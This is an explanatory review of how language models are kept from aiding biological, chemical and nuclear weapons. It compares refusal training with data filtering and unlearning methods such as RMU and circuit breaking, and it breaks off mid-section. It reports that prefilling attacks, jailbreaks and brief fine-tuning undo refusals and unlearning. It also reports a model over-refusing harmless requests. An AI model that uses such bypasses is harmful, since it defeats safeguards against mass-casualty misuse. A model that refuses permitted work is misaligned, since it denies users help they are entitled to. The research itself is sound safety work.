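# Teaching refusals or removing knowledge: how language models are kept from helping with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

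## What do refusal training and capability removal each try to do?

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting it, piece by piece, across an enormous body of writing that includes textbooks, journal articles and web forums. A small part of that writing bears on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A developer who does not want a model to help anyone build such weapons has two broad options. Refusal training teaches the model to decline by training it on refusal demonstrations, which are texts in which an assistant turns down a harmful request. Capability removal tries to produce a model that lacks the knowledge altogether, usually in one of two ways. In data filtering, the developer removes text on the unwanted topic from the training corpus. In unlearning, the developer trains the model on the full corpus and then trains it further to erase part of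 what it learned.

Refusal training changes a model's propensity, or tendency to act in a certain way. Capability removal targets its knowledge. Researchers say a model "knows" a fact when it can supply the fact without finding it in the user's message.

As a harmless example, suppose a guild of magicians persuades a developer to protect the method behind an invented stage trick, the Vanishing Lantern, which only a few old handbooks explain. A user asks three models how the trick works. The first was trained on the handbooks and then trained to refuse, and it replies that it can't discuss the guild's secrets. The second was trained on neither the handbooks nor refusals, and it either says it doesn't know or makes up an explanation involving mirrors. The third was trained to refuse but not on the handbooks. It gives the same reply as the first, so the user can't tell those two apart.

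The two approaches give different results when a user tries to get around them. A jailbreak, meaning a wording or trick that gets a model past its refusals, extracts the real method from the model that knows it, but only the story about mirrors from the model that never read the handbooks. If the user instead pastes in a page from one of the handbooks, a model with no training to decline will explain it, even if it had never read the handbooks, while a model that learned to refuse may still refuse. Each approach can also make a model less useful. A model that declines too readily will turn away a student asking about the history of stage lighting, which is called over-refusal. A model that never read the handbooks will be worse at every other trick they described.

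EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the research group's filtering experiments, argues that a model with no dangerous knowledge can reveal little, even if a jailbreak keeps it from ever refusing. The argument applies to what the model has stored, so it doesn't cover dangerous information that a user pastes into the prompt.

### Where in training each method acts

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge general corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on about 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from some 410 million web documents. Midtraining, which some papers call annealing, is shorter and uses selected, higher-quality data. O'Brien and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for it, half of them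 ordinary web text and most of the rest academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked instructions. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, typically with example conversations and people's judgements of which answers are better.

Developers normally add refusal demonstrations in post-training, though they can mix them into earlier stages too. Filtering removes text before the model trains on it, so it applies to pretraining and midtraining data. It makes sense to filter midtraining data too because it contains a lot of science, and O'Brien and colleagues filtered both stages in their main models. A filter can drop whole documents or, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), individual tokens. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried a variant that collects dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and harmful applications)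 in a separate module during pretraining, so that the developer can delete the module later.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge a model already has. A developer picks a forget domain, the knowledge to remove, and a retain domain, the knowledge to keep, and trains the model to lose the first without damaging the second. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published a method of this kind called RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text. They prefer unlearning to filtering partly because it can be done later. Many companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on their own data, and a malicious customer could use this to put filtered knowledge back. A company can run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before it serves the result, when it is too late to filter the pretraining corpus.

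### Why mass-casualty weapons are a separate category

Models can cause harm by writing insults, scams or bad medical advice, and developers have mostly dealt with these by training models to refuse, not by removing knowledge. Weapons are different partly because the worst case is so much worse. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a 2025 Anthropic post by Chen, Tucker and colleagues, describes the worry as people with only basic technical training gaining the means to develop weapons of mass destruction. O'Brien and colleagues recount that Anthropic had already switched on stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model that year because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help of that kind.

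The harm is also irreversible, so developers can't rely on trial and error. When harms are frequent and small, users can report a failure and the developer can patch the model, but a patch won't stop an epidemic that has already begun. A refusal that fails once in ten thousand attempts may be good enough protection against abusive text, but far from good enough when a single failure could lead to an attack.

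Removal is conceivable because building a weapon takes precise information that appears in relatively few documents, just as the Lantern's method appears in a few handbooks. By contrast, any model that writes fluent prose can write an insult. O'Brien and colleagues use this difference to explain a puzzling result. Earlier teams had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of pretraining data, and their models, after ordinary safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology text and saw no such effect. They suspect that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it well, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes only from the documents that contain it. This is speculation, as they acknowledge, because the experiments they compare used different models, data and tests. It does fit the Lantern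 example, though, since a model can learn to be rude from almost any text but can learn the Lantern's method from only a few.

Capability removal targets hazardous knowledge, which is necessary but not enough to make a weapon. Li and colleagues point out that a model with plenty of this knowledge may still lack the reasoning to combine it into the right sequence of steps.

### Served through an interface, or handed over

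How much protection either method must provide depends on who holds the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to produce the finished model. Many companies keep the parameters on their own servers, where they can inspect both the text users send and the text the model returns. Anthropic's report on the safeguards for its more capable models lists classifiers that screen conversations in real time, monitoring after the fact, and access controls. Refusal is one safeguard among several there. If someone finds a wording that gets past it, a classifier may still block the answer, and the company can close the account or retrain the model.

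An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Its developer cannot screen conversations that take place on other people's computers or watch for patterns of abuse. The International AI Safety Report (2025, quoted in O'Brien et al.) notes that once the parameters are public, there is no way to roll back every existing copy. The serious problem for refusals is that anyone who downloads the model can also train it further. In the Lantern example, someone who downloads the model that learned the method only has to train away its refusals, while someone who downloads the model trained without the handbooks has to find the handbooks.

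Researchers use "tamper resistance" to mean how much further training a safeguard withstands before it fails. EleutherAI argues that suppressing knowledge a model has already learned is plausibly effective only where users go through an interface that the developer monitors. This matters more as open models improve, and O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open models were only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones.

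Serving a model through an interface also makes it easier to accommodate legitimate users. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could offer an unlearned model to the general public and the unrestricted original to virologists or security professionals whose identity and purpose it has checked. An open-weight developer cannot do this, because anything it releases is available to everyone.

### How researchers measure what a model knows

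Refusals are fairly easy to measure. A tester sends a model a set of harmful requests and records the share it complies with, called the attack success rate. Knowledge is harder to measure, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the answer. The standard benchmark is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. Academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions at a cost of over $200,000. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, breaks these down into 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Despite its name, WMDP has no nuclear or radiological questions.

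Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability, without asking it to write anything. Training a model to refuse in words can therefore do little to mask what it knows. To check their unlearned models further, they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to see whether the right answers could still be recovered from it.

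The name includes "proxy" because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself help anyone who wanted to build a weapon. The questions instead cover less dangerous material close to the real hazard. Li and colleagues say a question may concern a precursor of the dangerous knowledge, a close neighbour of it, or one component of it. For the Lantern, the equivalent would be to ask about stage mirrors and concealed lighting but never about the trick itself. The hope is that a model that fails those questions also doesn't know how the trick is done.

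Li and colleagues tested that hope using 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. They ran two models on this private set before and after unlearning, and each time accuracy was similar to accuracy on the public questions. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions reflect knowledge of more sensitive material, though the test covered only biology and the private questions were also multiple-choice. In their interpretation, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help, but a high score does not establish that it is dangerous.

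WMDP's multiple-choice format is a weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer, which takes no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on the biology questions. They then gave three language models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the rate of blind guessing, and all three got the same 405 questions right, 31.81% of the set. One model's training data ended before WMDP was released, so the models probably had not simply memorised the test.

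The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained for comparison scored 52.79% on the full set, less than seven points above the longest-answer rule, which left little room to measure a loss of knowledge. They therefore dropped the 405 questions and kept the remaining 868 as a "robust" subset, where the same model scored 43.20%. They also built a version of 1,076 questions that never shows the model the options side by side and scores each answer separately by its probability, adjusted for length.

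Dropping the 405 questions may overcorrect. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes two ways a model can answer without seeing the question. It may spot the odd option out, or it may infer the question from the options, which takes knowledge of the subject. Results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some of the second was happening. On the 405 questions, their unfiltered model scored 73.33% and their most heavily filtered one 49.14%. Filtering out biology texts should not have lowered the score that much if the models were only spotting the odd option out.

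The cybersecurity questions have a similar problem. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports results on 28 of them after an attack on an unlearned model. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions where the attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests the same problem. The questions also don't closely match the texts that Li and colleagues supplied for unlearning. In *SHRED* (2026), a keyword search found some trace of the correct answer in those texts for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore forget all the supplied cybersecurity texts and still answer many of the questions from what it had learned from other texts.

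Because guessing earns 25%, raw scores make removal look weaker than it is. The usual remedy is a chance-corrected reduction:

reduction = (baseline score − new score) / (baseline score − chance)

Suppose a model scores 61% before removal and 34% after, on a test where guessing would score 25%. The 27-point drop is 44% of the original score, but it is 75% of the 36 points that were above chance, so the corrected reduction is 75%. A model that fell all the way to guessing would show a reduction of 100%. Chen and colleagues report their filtering result this way, so a drop from 33.7% to 30.8% becomes a reduction of one third. When the baseline is that close to chance, the correction makes small changes look large, because it divides them by only 8.7 points.

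The formula also assumes that perfect removal would lower the score to 25%, which is doubtful for WMDP. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions to be harmless, so a well-targeted method should not change the model's answers to them. For the model in that study, which started at 58%, this puts the floor at about 30%. With a floor of 30% instead of 25%, the fall from 61% to 34% in the invented case becomes a reduction of 87%.

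## How are refusals taught during pretraining, and what do they achieve?

Developers usually teach refusals in post-training, after the model has already trained on any harmful text in its corpus. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead add refusals to the pretraining corpus. They argue that ordinary safety training only suppresses what a model learned earlier, so a little further training can bring it back. They expect a model that learns refusals during pretraining to retain them better. To test this, they built SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, very small by commercial standards.

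The method removes harmful pages from the corpus but, unlike capability removal, puts much of their content back in another form.

### Rebuilding the corpus

Maini and colleagues first had a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, grade a sample of web pages from 0, suitable for any audience, to 5, which covers hate speech, threats and instructions for illegal or harmful acts. Mild swearing is enough for a 1. They used the grades to train a small classifier and to pick a 7-billion-parameter language model that could grade pages cheaply. Each document got the higher of the classifier's and the language model's scores, because the team cared more about catching harmful text than about sparing harmless text. On held-out pages, the pair caught 95% of the text that GPT-4o-mini had graded 1 or above, compared with 3% for a profanity checker from an earlier corpus.

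The drawback is false alarms. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) ran the classifier released by Maini and colleagues on a different corpus, then had a much stronger model re-grade 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5. The stronger model confirmed 2.7% of them as severe and judged 61% benign. Typical false alarms included domain-registration records, search-engine spam, source code and safety data sheets. The error rate on SafeLM's own corpus may have been different, but taking the higher of two scores makes false alarms more likely.

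A language model rewrote the pages that scored from 1 to 3. Its instructions were to turn each page into a teacher's script, a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between parent and child, usually for a middle-school audience, keeping the original ideas and making every sentence safe to read on its own. A page about postcards of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. If the handbooks on the Vanishing Lantern went through this step, SafeLM would probably still learn how the trick works, along with a warning.

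A language model turned each of the worst pages, those scored 4 or 5, into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful drawn from the page and an assistant refuses. The assistant had to refuse clearly, explain why, avoid judging the user, and offer an alternative where one made sense. Maini and colleagues called these dialogues RefuseWeb. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with varied names and occupations so that the new model would be trained on refusals in many settings.

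They then created another dataset, Moral Education, by having a model rewrite each dialogue as a web article on the ethical point behind the refusal. The articles are written in the third person and resemble pages from an educational site. This is meant to expose the model being trained to the reasons for refusing in ordinary prose as well as in conversations.

In the last part of the method, Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker, meaning roughly "potentially unsafe content", at random points in harmful text and never in safe text. The markers amounted to 5% of the passage's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%. A model trained this way learns to predict the marker around harmful material, and their decoding procedure, SafeBeam, uses those predictions when the model writes. At each step, SafeBeam estimates how likely the marker is to come next after each of several possible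 continuations. It discards the half with the highest estimates and keeps the most probable of the rest.

### What each part contributed

After pretraining, every version of the model went through post-training in which about 10% of the examples were refusals. The versions then looked much alike, with attack success rates that Maini and colleagues describe as near zero. Earlier research had shown that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so to tell the versions apart, the team fine-tuned each one on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested them again.

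| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths fine-tuning | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rewritten pages (scores 1 to 3) | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Plus moral-education articles | 20.0% | −5.1 points |
| Plus markers and SafeBeam | about 8% | about −12 points |

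The numbers measure how well refusals survive brief, unrelated training. They don't measure what the model knows or show what would happen if someone fine-tuned it on harmful examples. The starting point is also unclear. Maini and colleagues say that the maths training nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which implies that it began at around 10%, too high to describe as near zero.

Training only on the safest pages made things worse, which Maini and colleagues attribute to the model never having seen unsafe text. This cut was very broad. When Minder and colleagues applied the released classifier to their own corpus, 22.6% of documents scored above 0, and many of those would have been harmless. So a developer can't infer from this result what would happen after removing a narrow technical subject and leaving the rest of the web alone.

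The rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with the safest-only model and by 5.2 points compared with the raw-text model. But rewriting both brings back subjects that the safest-only model wasn't trained on and presents them with warnings and explanations. To separate these effects, one would have to add the same pages back without rewriting them, and Maini and colleagues don't report that test.

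Adding RefuseWeb is the closest thing in the experiment to a test of refusal demonstrations in pretraining. It cut the rate by a quarter, from 33.6% to 25.1%. Some of that drop could come from the dialogue format, which also gives the model early practice at being an assistant. A control with the same number of dialogues on harmless subjects would have shown how much. The refusals were also added to a corpus that already contained the rewritten pages, so a developer who adds refusals to raw web text may not see the same 8.5-point drop.

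The moral-education articles lowered the rate by 5.1 points, a smaller drop than the refusals or the rewriting produced, in both absolute and relative terms. Maini and colleagues say the articles brought the largest gain, which doesn't match their own numbers. The version with the articles did have the lowest rate of any without markers. But the team added the articles last and made them from the refusal dialogues, so the experiment can't show what they would do alone.

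The drop to about 8% comes from combining the markers with SafeBeam, so it reflects a change in how the model generates text as well as in how it was trained. Maini and colleagues also tried adding the markers only in post-training, after standard pretraining, and the rate after maths fine-tuning was about 30%. They conclude that markers have to be added early. But with standard pretraining, that model presumably also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and articles, any of which could explain part of the gap. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also generate text without SafeBeam, so the 8% figure applies mainly to a model that the developer serves itself.

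SafeLM's pretraining corpus made it less likely to produce harmful text before any post-training. Maini and colleagues turned existing sets of harmful requests into unfinished texts and had models continue them straight after pretraining. The standard model produced harmful continuations 44% of the time and SafeLM 11%.

Rewriting, refusals and moral education together seem to have reduced general ability little, but the tests could hardly have detected a large drop, because a model this small has little advanced knowledge to lose. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the raw-text model scored 42.8% and the model trained with all three methods scored 42.9%. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, they scored 27.4% and 28.8%, where guessing would score 25%.

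### Which harms the refusals cover

The prompt used to generate RefuseWeb lists eight kinds of harm as example categories for the requests: harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual or adult content, and privacy. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are not on the list.

The words "such as" mean the list may not be complete, and the subject of each dialogue depended on the page it was based on. If a page about making a weapon scored 4 or 5, the generating model could have written a weapons request and labeled it as physical harm. The dataset is public, so a researcher could count how often this happened, but Maini and colleagues do not report a count.

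The team did consider weapons elsewhere. Their scoring prompt gives "WMD" as an example of a reason for a high score. They also propose that anyone who releases a training corpus should publish a safety report card counting harmful phrases in 14 categories, one of which covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons along with explosives. So they measured how often the corpus mentioned such weapons but did not list them among the things to refuse. They give no reason for the omission, which may reflect the list they started from more than any view on weapons.

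The scoring rubric may matter more than the list. It measures whether a text suits a general audience, and most of its criteria concern tone, such as slurs, threats, explicit content or unprofessional advice. Brief mentions of weaponry score 3, which sends a page to rewriting rather than refusal. A scorer that looks for offensive text is a poor tool for finding dangerous text written politely. A sober journal article containing hazardous biology might well score 0 and enter the corpus unchanged, though this is a guess from the rubric's wording.

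The attack tests have the same gap. Maini and colleagues used requests from four general collections (HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and a set from the Trojan Detection Challenge competition) and reported one combined rate for all subjects. They don't say how many of the requests, if any, concern CBRN weapons. The fall in the combined rate from 38.8% to 20.0% therefore doesn't show whether SafeLM would refuse a weapons request more reliably than the standard model.

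### When in pretraining to begin

Maini and colleagues changed the corpus from the start of training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which shares five authors with that work, used the same datasets to test whether this was the best time to start. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, adding the rewritten pages, refusals and articles after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. The models saw only safe pages until then, and one further model saw only safe pages throughout.

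Straight after pretraining, with ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe pages was again the least safe. The safest models were those that started training on refusals and rewritten text 20% or 60% of the way through. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the markers mean. For models that had also been fine-tuned on maths, the best starting point is 20% to 60% according to the team's abstract but 0% or 20% according to the caption of the relevant chart, so only 20% fits both.

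Starting early did not harm general ability. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model with the earliest start scored 12.7%, while the model trained only on safe pages scored 6.0%. The rewritten pages may therefore have helped the model keep facts that a broad filter removes. This is useful for facts about history but would be unwelcome for facts about pathogens.

Minder and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a related method. They inserted short first-person comments, in the voice of an assistant with a stated set of values, into about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters. Adding comments throughout pretraining made models better at following the stated values and at handling unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Adding them only in midtraining made models at least as resistant to jailbreaks. Minder and colleagues suspect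 that seeing the comments shortly before post-training strengthens the refusals a model learns there. In a smaller experiment, models trained on comments that explained why one should refuse were less resistant to jailbreaks than models trained on the standard comments.

Their fine-tuning test also counts against the main claim for SafeLM. After 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, attack success on a set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across their models, and starting at the first token of pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. These models learned from comments about values rather than refusal dialogues, so SafeLM's method may be more robust. Even so, early teaching alone evidently doesn't guarantee that refusals will last, and a small amount of safety data in later training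 can provide much of the protection.

### Teaching a model to check its own text

Pretraining can also teach a model to notice when a text has become harmful. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this with Safety Reflection Pretraining (SRP). They divide each document into segments of up to about 100 words, normally ending at a sentence break. A small safety classifier labels each segment, and they insert a short note right after it that reads "safe" or "unsafe", with the type of harm if unsafe. After an unsafe note they add the marker that ends a document, so the model learns to stop there. Post-training uses the same notes, including one on the user's request at the start of each answer.

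SafeLM's markers are similar to SRP's notes, but they are placed at random, so a marker can appear before the passage it refers to. In SRP, each note is a judgement on the words just before it. The model practises making that judgement throughout pretraining and can act on it without a special decoding procedure.

Li, Tang and colleagues motivate the method with an invented world of drugs and health effects, in which models should say what a drug does but refuse to name a drug that would cause a given harm. The team removed every training statement that went from a harm to the drug behind it, and kept those that went from drug to effect. After refusal training, models still gave the forbidden answer 30.6% of the time under one kind of attack and 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning, because they had inferred it from the remaining statements. When the team instead rewrote the forbidden statements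 with warnings, the rates were 43.0% and 62.0%.

Removing every statement that mentioned a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. SRP kept accuracy at 75.00%, with rates of 7.6% and 2.2%. The models were tiny and learned from template sentences, so the figures mean little outside that setting. The more interesting finding is that filtering out harmfully phrased text can leave the facts in, and a model that keeps the facts can put them to harmful use.

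For real text, the team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from an educational web corpus and, before any post-training, tested them on the unfinished harmful texts that Maini and colleagues had released. The attack success rate was 9.89% for the standard model, 2.92% for SRP and 1.01% for SRP-Hint, a variant that adds to each note a short hint about what the next segment will say. Maini and colleagues found a much higher rate, 44%, for their own standard model of the same size on this type of test. Differences in corpus or grading could explain the gap, but whatever the cause, SRP's 2.92% can't be fairly compared with SafeLM's 11% to judge which method works better.

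Under a prefilling attack, a standard way of getting past refusals, the pretraining notes helped only when post-training also included notes. The model with no notes at any stage gave harmful answers 64.24% of the time. With notes only in pretraining, the rate was 65.45%, so ordinary post-training had erased whatever the base model had gained. Notes only in post-training lowered the rate to 17.68%, and notes in both stages lowered it to 7.47%. Most of the protection therefore came from the post-training notes, but adding notes in pretraining more than halved the remaining rate of harmful answers. SafeLM's rate under the same attack was 60.91%, close to that of a standard model.

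SRP also relies on the developer controlling how the model is fine-tuned and prompted. When the developer mixes a few dozen of its own examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and prompts the model to begin with a safety note, attack success is 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without those two measures, the rates are 20.75% and 79.5%. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave both out, and Li, Tang and colleagues say their method doesn't solve that case.

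### Does SafeLM refuse too much?

A model that refuses nearly everything will have a low attack success rate, so a low rate means little without a test on harmless requests. Maini and colleagues used 300 harmless requests from PHTest, a collection covering controversial or harmful-sounding subjects, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the model helped or refused. They found no sign that their pretraining increased over-refusal, and they write in a chart caption that it made the model more helpful. But in the paper's introduction they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

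Li, Tang and colleagues tested the models on 300 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, using the same grading instructions and a newer grader. SafeLM was helpful on 88.66% of them, their standard model on 93.67%, and SRP on 96.00%. In two refusals they quote, SafeLM declined to write a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that it would be culturally inappropriate, and to draft an advertisement for nappies on the grounds that the product was for children.

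They call the problem severe, which is stronger than the Alpaca figures support. The gap between SafeLM and the standard model is about 15 requests out of 300, and a grader preferred SafeLM's answers to the reference answers 38% of the time, against about 23% for the other models. They also point to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where SafeLM scored 13.12% and their standard model scored 27.36%. But SafeLM had different post-training data, which could account for much of that difference.

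Better evidence comes from Minder and colleagues, who had no part in building either SafeLM or SRP. They found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of benign prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own 1.7-billion-parameter models. When they gave the pretrained SafeLM their own post-training instead of the original, over-refusal dropped to 17.3%, in line with their other models, and attack success rose. So the released SafeLM does refuse too much, but much of this seems to come from its post-training, along with some of its resistance to attack.

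Sam and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. All their models had the same post-training, and those trained on the refusals and rewritten text earlier in pretraining complied with more of the harmless Alpaca requests. If refusal dialogues in the corpus made models needlessly cautious, one would expect these models to comply with fewer.

False alarms in the scoring could still contribute to refusals of harmless requests. RefuseWeb is made from pages that scored 4 or 5, and if many of those pages were harmless, the generating model had to either invent a harmful request or write a refusal of an innocent one. Enough refusals of innocent requests would teach a model to turn away people asking about source code or safety data sheets. Nobody has yet checked how many of the dialogues contain such refusals.

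## Do refusals and unlearning last once the model has learned the knowledge?

Suppose a model has learned how the Vanishing Lantern works, and a developer trains it on an example in which a user asks about the trick and an assistant declines. The training adjusts the parameters to make that refusal more likely after that request. A model that still knows the method can fit the example just as well as one that has lost it, so nothing in the training favors removing the knowledge.

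### A thin layer over intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside small models to see what fine-tuning changes. To be certain what a model could do beforehand, they built some models without training, using a tool that converts a short program into a language model's parameters. One such model counted how often a letter, such as "a", appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a different letter, "b", on strings where the b's always outnumbered the a's by the same amount. A model can get all of these right by still counting the a's and adding a constant.

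Fine-tuning tended to produce this kind of shortcut, a small adjustment on top of an unchanged ability, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. They found the same pattern in small models that had learned to count through ordinary training. Deleting a few weights or neurons could bring back the old behaviour, and a simple classifier could still read the old answer from the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning a model on a little of its original training data restored the supposedly lost ability within a few updates. Experiments on language models trained on simple stories gave similar results.

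None of these models had learned to refuse anything, so Jain and colleagues argued by analogy. If safety training is also a wrapper, a developer could accidentally remove it while fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task.

Later results from full-size chat models fit the analogy well. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) sent harmful requests to a refusal-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model complied with 12.4% of them when asked directly and with 84.9% under a prefilling attack. That attack doesn't involve retraining, so the model must already have been able to answer. The requests covered harms in general, so the figures aren't specific to weapons.

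Further training also weakens refusals, even when the new data is harmless, as the maths and chemistry tests by Maini and colleagues and by Minder and colleagues showed. The wrapper account gives a plausible reason. If a refusal is a small adjustment, later training can easily disturb it, while the underlying knowledge remains because nothing in that training counteracts it.

Someone who wants to remove the refusals can do it faster. O'Brien and colleagues report that safety fine-tuning and other post-training methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of training on harmful material. A step is one update of the parameters on a small batch of text, so a few dozen steps is a tiny amount of training compared with what produced the model.

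### How RMU scrambles hazardous knowledge

Unlearning is supposed to do better by going after the knowledge itself. RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes on to the next layer. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and trains a second copy with a loss in two parts:

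forget loss = average over tokens of hazardous text of ‖new activation − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over tokens of harmless text of ‖new activation − original activation‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here u is a random direction, chosen once and then fixed, and c sets how far to push along it. The double bars measure the distance between two activations. Minimising the forget loss pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector, while minimising the retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. α balances the two losses, and Li and colleagues set it between 350 and 1,600 depending on the model.

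The direction in which the activations are pushed hardly matters. In an earlier version, the team steered them towards those of a novice in the subject, but further tests showed that the benefit came from making the activations larger. Later layers have difficulty processing oversized activations from an early layer, so the model struggles to follow text about, for example, modifying a virus.

The hazardous biology text came from the research papers behind the WMDP questions. For the harmless text, Li and colleagues used general encyclopaedia articles instead of the harmless biology papers they had collected. They found that the method worked better when the two sets of text were very different, because training on similar text restored some of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

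| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU removed between 82% and 89% of the three models' measured biology knowledge, after correcting for chance, and lowered their general knowledge scores by at most two points. Scores in neighbouring subjects fell further. Zephyr-7B dropped from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions, about the score expected from guessing, and from 65% to 45% on computer security. Its college biology score fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. Training on encyclopaedia articles evidently does little to preserve ordinary virology knowledge.

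Li and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for wordings that would make Yi-34B answer one hazardous question in each subject succeeded within 50 steps on the original model. On the unlearned model, the search was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a single GPU.

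There was already some reason to doubt that either result showed removal. RMU updates only three neighbouring layers, so every other layer keeps its original parameters. The later layers receive scrambled activations, but whatever they had stored is still there. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model on the cybersecurity texts they had used for unlearning, and its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They concluded that RMU, which they had designed for models served through an interface, doesn't reduce the risk from open-weight models.

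### Circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues built on RMU to stop a model from producing harmful answers of any kind. Their method, circuit breaking, also compares a model in training with a frozen copy, but it has a different target for the harmful text:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity between the new and original activations on harmful text)

retain loss = distance between the new and original activations on harmless text

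Cosine similarity is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the ones that used to lead to a harmful answer. The developer doesn't have to choose a random direction or decide how far to push the activations, as RMU requires. Zou and colleagues found that those choices needed a lot of tuning. All the weight is on the rerouting loss at the start of training, and it shifts gradually until the two losses count equally at the end.

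The harmful text consists of answers an assistant should never give. The team trained on these answers without the requests, because a request would trigger a refusal in a model that already refuses well, and training would never reach the activity that produces the answer. They added refusals to the harmless set to preserve the model's existing refusals.

Averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Under prefilling, Llama 3's compliance fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The models' general ability hardly changed.

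None of the nine attacks retrained the model, though, which people can do to a model they have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues report that a 2025 comparison by Che and colleagues, which tested safeguards by tampering with the models, found circuit breaking the most tamper resistant. But O'Brien and colleagues also conclude from nine earlier papers that retraining can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps. Even circuit breaking therefore seems unlikely to withstand retraining for long.

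### Hidden or gone?

When retraining restores a model's answers, it may have uncovered knowledge that was still there or taught the knowledge again. The cybersecurity test by Li and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities, because they retrained the model on texts about the subject they tested. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that can distinguish them.

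They define removal strictly. For example, if a method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the resulting parameters should contain no information about whether the answer was 1948 or 1949. Mathematically, the mutual information between the parameters and the answer is zero.

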